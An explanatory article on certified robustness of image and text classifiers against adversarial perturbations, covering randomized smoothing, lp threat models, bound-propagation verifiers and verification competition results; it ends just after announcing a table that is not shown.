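# Certified robustness beyond one threat model: guarantees across classifier families and perturbation types

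## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what ties it to one threat model?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which score every class and return the one with the highest score. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make such a network return a different class. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, in which noise too faint for a person to notice changes the network's answer for a picture of a panda to "gibbon". Certified robustness is the field that tries to prove, for a given input, that no adversarial example exists within stated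 limits.

A threat model defines what an attacker can change and by how much. For an input x, it gives a perturbation set B(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker could submit. A classifier F is robust at x if F(x') = F(x) for every x' in B(x). A certificate is a proof that this holds for the whole set, which is usually infinite or far too large to check one member at a time.

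Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write a certificate as a yes/no rule. If the rule returns yes at x, then F gives the same class everywhere in B(x). A method is sound if its yes is never wrong. For methods that estimate quantities from random samples, soundness allows a small error probability that the user fixes in advance, often 0.1%. A no means either that an adversarial example exists or that the method was too weak to rule one out, so a method that always returned no would still be sound. Some methods are also complete, meaning that they return no only when an adversarial example exists. However, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point out that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, and that the known algorithms take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Most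 work on large models therefore accepts an incomplete method and tries to make it certify more of the inputs that are robust.

A certificate is tight if no larger guarantee could follow from the same information about the classifier. Randomized smoothing, a recurring example in this subject, replaces a base classifier with a vote over its answers on many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives a guarantee from the vote shares alone. This guarantee is tight because, for any change larger than it allows, some base classifier with exactly the same vote shares would have its smoothed answer flipped. The actual classifier may well be robust to much larger changes, but proving that would require more information about it than the vote shares.

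When the perturbation set is a ball around the input, the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball the method can certify. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies to a radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured radius as Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they reported certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of size 1.0 can change a single colour value from zero to full brightness, or shift a thousand values by about 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

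A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer can be wrong. Only certified accuracy measures correctness, and it relies on labelled test data. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for everything, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the answers are wrong. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, so a certificate is no evidence that the input is clean. They also warn that certification may amount to "security theater". That seems too strong where the attacker really is limited to the threat model. If the altered input lies within the stated distance of the original and the certificate covers that distance, the classifier gives the same answer as it would have given for the original, which is what a user of a perception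 system mostly wants to know. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the certificate must cover the changes that would turn the received input back into the original. For distances, these are the same as the changes the attacker can make. For text they may differ, since an attacker who inserts words can only be covered by a certificate against deletions.

### Proof against any attack, or survival of known ones

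The usual alternative to certification is to attack the classifier and measure its empirical robust accuracy. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use this term for the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right even under the best available attack. A stronger attack can only lower this number, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and no future attack within the threat model can reduce it.

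The gap between the two bounds matters because researchers have often misjudged it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that survived the attacks their inventors tried but that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Mangal and colleagues also state that certified accuracy measured on clean data is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays inside the ball. Their theorem assumes that the true label never changes inside the ball, which seems harmless for small balls but becomes a problem for large ones.

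### Measuring the size of a change

Most certificates describe the perturbation set with an lp norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. For finite p of at least 1, the norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. The l-infinity norm, the limiting case, is the largest absolute change. The l0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that changed. The table applies four of these measures to a small vector and to a change that the next paragraphs discuss.

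| Norm | What it measures | Change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | Adding 0.1 to each of 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 3,072 |
| l1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 307.2 |
| l2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | about 5.54 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In two dimensions, the set of points within a fixed distance of the centre is a diamond for l1, a circle for l2 and a square for l-infinity. If only one entry may change, the l0 set is a cross along the two axes.

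A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. If no value is too near the maximum, adding 0.1 to all of them makes the picture slightly brighter, and a person would still give it the same label. This change has size 0.1 in l-infinity but 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, in l2. That is much larger than the largest radius in the ImageNet results above, even though ImageNet pictures are much bigger. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, the same brightening has an l2 size of about 38.8. An l2 certificate of radius 3.0 at that size covers a uniform brightening of about two steps out of 255.

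The same arithmetic applies to any conversion between norms. Cullen and colleagues note that a certified l2 radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d for an input with d values, because small changes to every value add up to a large Euclidean distance. For the 32 by 32 image, an l2 radius of 0.5 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.009. An attacker can therefore leave the certified ball by making many small changes, none of which alters a value by more than 1%.

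*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a stronger example than brightness. People barely notice slight rotations and shifts of an image, but these can produce a large distance in any lp norm because every edge moves to new pixels. Mohapatra (2021), in *Generalizing Robustness Verification for Machine Learning*, groups colour shifts and lighting adjustments with these changes.

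Even if a bigger ball could be certified, it would include changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two alterations of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One has l2 size 24.3 and is nearly imperceptible. The other has size 23.2 and removes the tennis ball. Any l2 ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the harmless change also includes the one that removes the tennis ball, so a classifier that is robust on the whole ball must be wrong somewhere in it. Switching to l-infinity does not help much. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites a change of 16/255, about 0.06, that gives a cat the look of a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is a valid ImageNet class. That change is smaller than the brightening by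 0.1. These are single photographs chosen to make the point, so they are little evidence of how common such conflicts are, but they do show that no choice of radius makes a ball contain exactly the images that look the same to a person. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) draws the same conclusion for lp threat models in general.

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define the set of all inputs a person would judge equivalent exactly enough to prove anything about it. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks together. Mangal and colleagues instead defend small lp balls as a minimum requirement. That seems right as a minimum, because a classifier that fails on invisible noise can't credibly be called robust to anything else. Going further means adding more perturbation sets, each with its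 own exact description. For brightness, the natural description is the amount added, and *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) measures such changes by their settings rather than by distance between pixels.

### What the proof depends on

A certificate can be limited in two separate ways, and removing one limit does not remove the other. First, its proof may rely on the geometry of one perturbation set. In smoothing with Gaussian noise, the overlap between the noise around the original input and the noise around the altered one depends only on the Euclidean distance between the inputs, and Cohen and colleagues show that the set their method certifies is exactly an l2 ball. Second, the proof may rely on the structure of one kind of model. Li and colleagues list a curvature-based method that works only when the network's activation functions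 have nonzero second derivatives, which excludes every network built on the common ReLU function, max(0, z).

White-box certificates, which are computed from the classifier's architecture and parameters, have the second tie. Bound propagation, the main family, passes ranges of possible inputs through the model one operation at a time until it has guaranteed ranges for the class scores. The proof needs no random sampling, so it has no statistical error, and it applies to the network itself. However, each new kind of operation needs its own rule, and time and memory grow with the size of the model. Mangal and colleagues cite verification tools that need up to five minutes per input on a small residual network that wasn't trained for certification. They conclude that white-box certification is mainly useful when designers build it into training.

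A black-box certificate uses only the classifier's outputs. The model could be a neural network of any design, a pipeline of several models, or a service that the certifier reaches over the internet. Randomized smoothing is the leading example. It certifies the smoothed classifier, though, and makes no promise about the base classifier when someone uses it without the noise. It also needs many queries. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on the hardware of 2019. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 and reach a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet at the small l2 radius of 0.14. Beside it they list a white-box result of 35% that needs a single pass through the model, on a different architecture, so the comparison is only a rough one. (The same two adjectives also describe attackers. A black-box certificate normally protects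 against a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model except the random draws.)

### Four claims that sound alike

Papers in this area often describe a method as "general", and the word can cover four different claims.

If a certificate holds for any classifier, its proof assumes nothing about how the model works inside. The Gaussian smoothing guarantee holds for any classifier, but it covers only one norm, one type of noise and one threat model.

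A certification method that works for any norm lets the user choose the norm and returns a certified radius in it. The method may still require a particular architecture. An attacker can also use a norm the user did not choose, which Cullen and colleagues regard as a serious weakness because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Generality over noise distributions applies only to smoothing. The defender chooses the noise, whereas the norm describes the attacker, so a technique that can analyse any noise may still produce guarantees in only one norm. The two are easy to confuse because each norm is usually paired with a particular noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), for example, follows earlier work in treating uniform noise as the best choice for l1 and Gaussian noise as the best for l2.

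Of the four claims, covering several threat models at once is the hardest to justify. If a single classifier has sound certificates for an l1 ball and an l2 ball around the same input, it is safe against an attacker who picks either ball, without further proof. But smoothing with uniform noise and smoothing with Gaussian noise produce two different classifiers, which can disagree about the class, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* introduces a rule to merge their answers and radii. Mohapatra instead enlarges the region certified for a single smoothed classifier, so that one model has several guarantees.

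Separate proofs against two kinds of change may not protect against an attacker who makes both at once. Suppose a content filter's answer flips only when the picture and the caption both change. One proof can correctly cover every change to the picture with the caption held fixed, and another can correctly cover every change to the caption with the picture held fixed, but an attacker who alters both still gets through. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing certificates have this gap in general. A change can stay within the certified limits for both text and images and still fall outside what the two proofs jointly guarantee.

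## How can one certificate hold for any classifier?

A proof that covers every classifier can't rely on how a particular one works, and an arbitrary classifier could change its answer after an arbitrarily small change to the input. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the classifier's vote over noisy copies of the input. When an attacker changes the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts but still overlaps heavily with the original, so the vote can change only by a small amount that depends on the noise and not on the classifier.

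Let f be the base classifier and let ε be Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each value in the input, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class c that has the highest probability of f(x + ε) = c. The defender fixes σ in advance and uses it for every input.

### The worst classifier with the same votes

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and an attacker adds a change δ. With two classes, the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on noisy copies of x + δ with probability above one half. Only p_A is known about f, so Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give A probability p_A around x, and find the one that gives A the lowest probability around x + δ. If A keeps its majority for that classifier, it keeps it for all the others, including f.

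A two-class classifier is determined by the region of input space where it answers A. Among regions with probability p_A under the noise around x, the worst has the lowest probability under the noise around x + δ. It should therefore consist of the points where the noise density around x + δ is smallest relative to the density around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, makes this exact. Let S be the set of points where the ratio of the density around x + δ to the density around x is at most some threshold t, with t chosen so that S has probability p_A around x. Any other region with the same probability around x leaves out some points of S and adds points outside S that have the same total probability around x. The points it leaves out have a ratio of at most t and the points it adds have a ratio above t, so the exchange cannot lower the region's probability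 around x + δ.

For Gaussian noise the ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. The ratio depends on z only through how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, with A on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and the other class beyond it.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Around x, the quantity δ·(z − x)/(σ‖δ‖) has a standard normal distribution. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of that distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The boundary must then sit at Φ⁻¹(p_A) for A to have probability p_A. Around x + δ the same quantity has mean ‖δ‖/σ, so the probability of A falls to

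Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius for two classes.

With more classes, A also has to beat each rival. Let p_B be an upper bound on the probability of every other class around x. The worst case for a rival B is the mirror image, a half-space on the far side, and its probability around x + δ can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring A to stay ahead gives the general radius:

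R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Setting p_B = 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, turns this back into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is tight because the half-space classifier's smoothed answer changes just beyond R. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R equals the distance to its boundary. Earlier proofs for the same noise, one based on differential privacy and one on information theory, gave smaller radii.

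Cohen and colleagues note an equivalent statement that is easier to picture. If p(x) is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) starts at about 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit. It therefore stays above zero for a distance of about 1.16, which means the vote share stays above one half.

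The argument depends on Gaussian noise only through the density ratio. Other noise distributions have different ratios and certify sets of different shapes. The number of input values d doesn't appear in the formula for R, but it does appear when the attacker's limit is measured in certain other norms.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

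1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second draw has to be fresh because the winner of a vote tends to have been lucky in it, so reusing the same copies would overstate the winner's share. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the runner-up can't have a true share above one half and the procedure then almost always abstains.

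The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, as Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) make explicit in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. Given k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. It uses the exact binomial distribution, so it's valid for any number of samples.

With σ = 0.5, n = 100,000, k = 99,000 and α = 0.001, the observed share is 99% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 98.90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the observed share is still 99%, but the bound drops to about 97.6% and the radius to about 0.99.

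The failure probability α bounds the chance that the random noise drawn for one input leads to an overstated radius. This bound holds for every input, including unusual ones and ones an attacker picked. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could therefore produce up to ten overstated radii on average. A much smaller α requires relatively few additional noise samples. The guarantee also assumes truly Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, both of which computers only approximate.

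Setting p_B to 1 − p_A avoids having to estimate the probabilities of the other classes, but it can give a much smaller radius than the general formula. Suppose A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%. The general formula would give a radius of 0.95σ, and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. If A had 45% and every other class at most 5%, the simplified procedure would abstain, although the general formula would certify a radius of about 0.76σ.

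### The ceiling set by sampling

Even if all n copies return A, p_A may be less than 1. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is then α^(1/n), the solution of pⁿ = α, so the largest radius the procedure can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum radius for α = 0.001.

| Samples | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
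| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. A classifier that returns A everywhere is robust at every distance, yet 100,000 samples certify it only to 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. Their summary of ImageNet results also lists σ = 0.5 beside the certified accuracy at radius 2.0. That σ is probably a mistake, because 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.91 when σ = 0.5.

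Since more samples help so little, the practical way to reach larger radii is to increase σ, but this lowers accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

### What "any classifier" leaves out

The theorem covers any function f, even a random one, but its conclusion concerns g, so anyone who relies on it must still add the noise and take the vote at prediction time. A prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate, and Cohen and colleagues predicted ImageNet classes from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to determine the class, and the prediction procedure abstains. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this because the certificate rules out a wrong class but not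 an abstention. A change just inside the certified radius can't alter g's true majority class, but it may push that class's share so close to one half that a finite vote usually ends in abstention.

The more serious restriction is that a useful certificate needs a base classifier that is right about most noisy copies, and the noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii are 1 or 2. A network trained on clean photographs has not been trained to handle this much noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The theorem holds for the ordinary networks they smoothed, but certified accuracy at radius zero was only 0.4% on ImageNet and 8.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 images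 in ten classes, where guessing would do better.

The standard remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy at radius zero to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. So in practice, "any classifier" means a classifier of any architecture that has been trained on noisy images.

Horváth and colleagues increase the certified radius further by averaging the class scores of several noise-trained networks that differ only in their random seed. The proof still applies when this average is the base classifier, because the ensemble is also a function f. Noise makes each network's scores fluctuate, and averaging k networks multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, where ζ is the correlation between networks. With ten networks and ζ = 0.5, that factor is 0.55. The leading class then wins on more of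 the noisy copies, which raises p_A. Ensembles of three to ten networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single member.

### A denoiser in front of a pretrained model

Retraining isn't always possible, for instance when the model is a service on someone else's computers. Denoised smoothing, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces to work by Salman and colleagues in 2020, puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and classifier together form one function of the noisy input, and the theorem holds for any such function. The only requirement is that the denoiser uses the noisy copy alone, not the original.

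Early denoisers had to be trained separately. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, already learn to remove Gaussian noise, and according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), off-the-shelf ones achieve state-of-the-art results in this role. At step t, the input of a diffusion model is an image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a shrinks as t grows. Multiplying the smoothing input x + ε by √a changes its noise variance from σ² to aσ². Setting aσ² equal to 1 − a gives a = 1/(1 + σ²), which determines the step at which to start denoising. Denoising one step at a time from there would multiply the computation needed for every noisy copy.

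A common pipeline on ImageNet combines a diffusion model with BEiT-L, a large pretrained image classifier. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare this pipeline with a noise-trained ResNet-50, a much smaller network, at σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy for both.

| l2 radius | Noise-trained ResNet-50 | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT-L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 55.2% |
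| 0.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | 48.2% |

The pretrained pipeline does better as the radius grows, without any training for the task. Part of its lead may come from using 10,000 samples per image, while the other approach uses 2,000. These results are for one noise level and are not the best either approach can do, since Cohen and colleagues found that a smaller σ works better at radius 0.5.

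The loss of accuracy is still large. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-L is 88.6% accurate on clean images, compared with the 59.4% in the table. Abstention explains little of the gap. The pipeline certified 91.8% of the images at radius zero, so it certified a wrong class for roughly a third of all images, compared with about 19% for the noise-trained network. A plausible reason is that the diffusion model fills in the detail destroyed by noise in the same wrong way for most copies, so most votes go to the same wrong class.

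### Attempts to cut the cost

Some methods reduce sampling without weakening the guarantee for each input. *RRISE* (2026) lists methods that stop sampling once the radius is stable, spend fewer samples on easy inputs or reuse results between related models. Stopping early keeps the guarantee valid if the lower bound is a confidence sequence, meaning that it holds at every sample count simultaneously. Lin and colleagues timed one such method at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. It certified practically the same share of images at radius 0.5 (45.6% against 45.4%). Horváth and colleagues fix the radius in advance and sample in stages, which cut the number of samples up to 55-fold in their experiments. All of these methods still run the base classifier on many noisy copies of each input.

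Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-bridged smoothing, which removes those runs. It passes the clean input through the network once and approximates the network near that input by a linear function. Under this approximation, the noise produces normally distributed class scores. A further approximation replaces their distribution with a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities, which is very quick to sample. The method draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often A has the highest probability, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count and puts the result into the Gaussian radius formula. It took 10.8 seconds per image on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, it reduced the time for one small network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

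Lin and colleagues state that the method preserves formal guarantees, but their argument doesn't establish this. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of lists, but not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the Dirichlet step when the spread of the scores is small, but the bound includes a constant they don't compute, and they don't subtract anything from p_A to account for this error. The linear approximation assumes small noise, whereas at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The theorem also requires the same function f at both x and x + δ, but the method builds a new approximation at each input.

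The reported results also show that the guarantee of Laplace-bridged smoothing does not hold input by input. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images at radius zero, while the reported figure for Laplace-bridged smoothing is 85.4%. Certification at radius zero requires only that the correct class have more than half the votes. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound falls short of the observed share by at most about half a percentage point, so that margin can't explain a 77-point gap unless the votes were almost exactly tied on most images. The 85.4% must therefore describe the approximation instead of the smoothed network. Training with noise, which should help any smoothed classifier, slightly lowered the method's figures. The method also needs the network's derivatives and last-layer weights, so unlike ordinary smoothing, it doesn't work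 on a black box.

Proxy certificates, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, openly replace the guarantee for each input with a weaker one. The proxy is a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the class score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method runs full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the population the system will be used on. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves images that smoothing fails to certify, since only those can be falsely approved.

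The chance of approval is itself a probability under Gaussian noise, so the theorem limits how much an attack of size r can raise it. To keep false approvals at or below 5% after the attack, the calibration must keep them below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) before the attack. For σ = 0.5, this limit is about 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. A few hundred images can't establish a rate as low as 0.08%, which is why no results are reported for the basic version at that radius.

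This proves that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and flipped by the attacker. The rate can be higher for a particular class or calibration set. The 0.1% in ordinary smoothing applies to random draws that the attacker can't influence, whereas the 5% applies to inputs. An attacker who can choose which photograph to submit could look for ones on which the proxy fails. The guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes that the clean inputs come from the same population as the calibration images.

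In exchange, the number of network runs per image falls from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the class. With the ResNet-50, 48.5% of images were both approved and correctly classified at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% under full smoothing. At radius 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. A second mode runs full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an input. It approves about as many images as smoothing alone and needs 829 runs per image on average at radius 0.14, but its guarantee still holds only on average because it doesn't check the proxy's approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method for monitoring and for auditing large datasets, where a few wrong approvals are tolerable.

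## How far can methods that read the model's structure be extended to other models?

Unlike randomized smoothing, white-box methods use the model's internal computations. They analyze how low the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, can fall within the perturbation set. If the margin stays positive for every rival, the prediction is the same everywhere in the set. The exact minimum usually takes too long to find, so most methods compute a lower bound on it and certify the prediction if that bound is positive for every rival.

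### Intervals and lines

A margin with two inputs shows how much the choice of bound matters. Let

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1),

where relu(z) = max(0, z), and let each input move by up to 0.5 around the point (1, 1).

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the output of each operation. Both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the first term of f lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.5 to 2.5, which includes negative values and so doesn't prove that f is positive. The lower bound is too loose because intervals don't record that both terms contain the same x1, and f could reach −0.5 only if x1 were 0.5 in the first term and 1.5 in the second.

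Linear bound propagation keeps that information because it bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs. Here both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so f equals (x1 + x2) − x1, which is x2. The bounds on f are 0.5 and 1.5, so f is positive throughout the set.

These bounds are exact only because neither ReLU can switch between its flat part and its sloping part. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the method encloses the ReLU between two lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. At z = 0, the upper line is above the ReLU by −lu/(u − l), called the slack of the bound, which is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1.

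For a deep network, the method works backwards from the margin, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. It replaces each output by its lower line where the weight is positive and by its upper line where the weight is negative, then repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The margin is then at least a·x + c everywhere in the perturbation set, where the coefficients a and the constant c are known. The method also needs l and u for every ReLU. It computes them by running the same procedure on the layers before that ReLU, and these extra runs account for much of the computation.

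### From chains of layers to any computation graph

Early versions of this procedure covered plain chains of layers. auto_LiRPA, a software library that Xu and colleagues described in 2020, applies it to any computation graph, meaning any network of operations in which the output of one can feed several others. The library requires a rule for each type of operation that takes ranges for the operation's inputs and returns linear functions that bound its output from below and above. It then visits the operations in reverse order. Where one output feeds several later operations, as in a network with skip connections, it adds the coefficients from all of them before moving on.

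If the rule for each operation is correct, the combined bound is correct too, so a new architecture needs new rules only for operations that the library doesn't yet cover. The tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) list support for structures including convolution, pooling, skip connections, recurrent networks and transformers, and for functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and trigonometric functions.

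The shape of the perturbation set matters in only two places: the ranges at the start and the final step, which minimises a·x + c over the set. Any set that allows this minimisation will do. For an lp ball of radius r around x0, the minimum is

a·x0 + c − r‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For example, if a = (3, −4), the attacker can lower the bound by 7r in an l-infinity ball, 5r in an l2 ball and 4r in an l1 ball. The user can therefore change both the architecture and the norm without a new proof, but each run covers only one perturbation set.

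### What attention costs

A correct rule can still be too loose to prove anything. Transformers are especially hard because their attention layers multiply variables by each other. For a product xy with x and y both between −1 and 1, one valid lower bound is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1 this gives −3, while the true product is 1. The error of such a bound can be as large as the width of one range times the width of the other, so doubling the size of the perturbation roughly quadruples the error. An attention score sums many such products, along with their errors.

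Softmax, which turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, adds more slack. It divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. Suppose there are two scores, z1 and z2, each between −1 and 1. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69 for the first weight. Rewriting that weight as 1/(1 + exp(z2 − z1)) gives the true range of 0.12 to 0.88. Much of the work on transformers involves finding better forms like this one. Another option is to change the model. The vision transformers in the competition use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function once training ends, instead of the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

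### Buying back the slack with time

Branch and bound removes slack by splitting a problem into smaller ones. Suppose the margin is f + 0.25, with the same f as before, and each input can move by 1 around the point (0, 1). Since x2 is never negative here, relu(x1 + x2) is at least as large as relu(x1), so the margin is at least 0.25. Linear bounds fail to prove this because both ReLUs can now be either active or inactive. The best choice of α, 0.5, gives only f ≥ 0.5·x2 − 0.5, so the proved lower bound on the margin is −0.25.

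Splitting the set by the sign of x1 gives two cases. Where x1 is at least 0, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and f = x2, which is at least 0. Where x1 is at most 0, relu(x1) is 0 and f = relu(x1 + x2), which is also at least 0. The margin is at least 0.25 in both cases, so the certificate holds.

A verifier repeats this step automatically. It picks an input range or a ReLU to split on, bounds each part, discards the parts with a positive margin and splits the others again. It stops when no parts remain or when it finds an input that changes the class. With enough time, this always gives an answer for a ReLU network, because the network is linear on any part where every ReLU has a fixed sign. But the number of parts can double with every split, so 20 ReLUs that can switch may produce more than a million parts.

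α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool of recent years, combines this search with linear bounds on graphics processors. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts to tighten the bound. The β stands for extra multipliers that bring the conditions of each split into the bound. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states. Competing tools describe the possible values differently, for example with zonotopes (boxes sheared and stretched into more general shapes), or borrow from logic solvers the habit of recording each failed combination so that the search never repeats it.

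### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95.4%. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 93.8%. The 2026 main track included benchmarks that were optional the year before, such as the vision transformers, so the slightly lower share doesn't mean the tool got worse. In both years, 1,080 of the problems involved two tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without those problems, it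 solved 92.3% in 2025 and 90.9% in 2026.

Many of the problems are unrelated to norm balls and involve checking whether a controller keeps a system stable, whether a database component stays within its error limit, or whether a prediction always rises when an input rises. Since 2026, a property can also relate the outputs of several networks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on classifiers and on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

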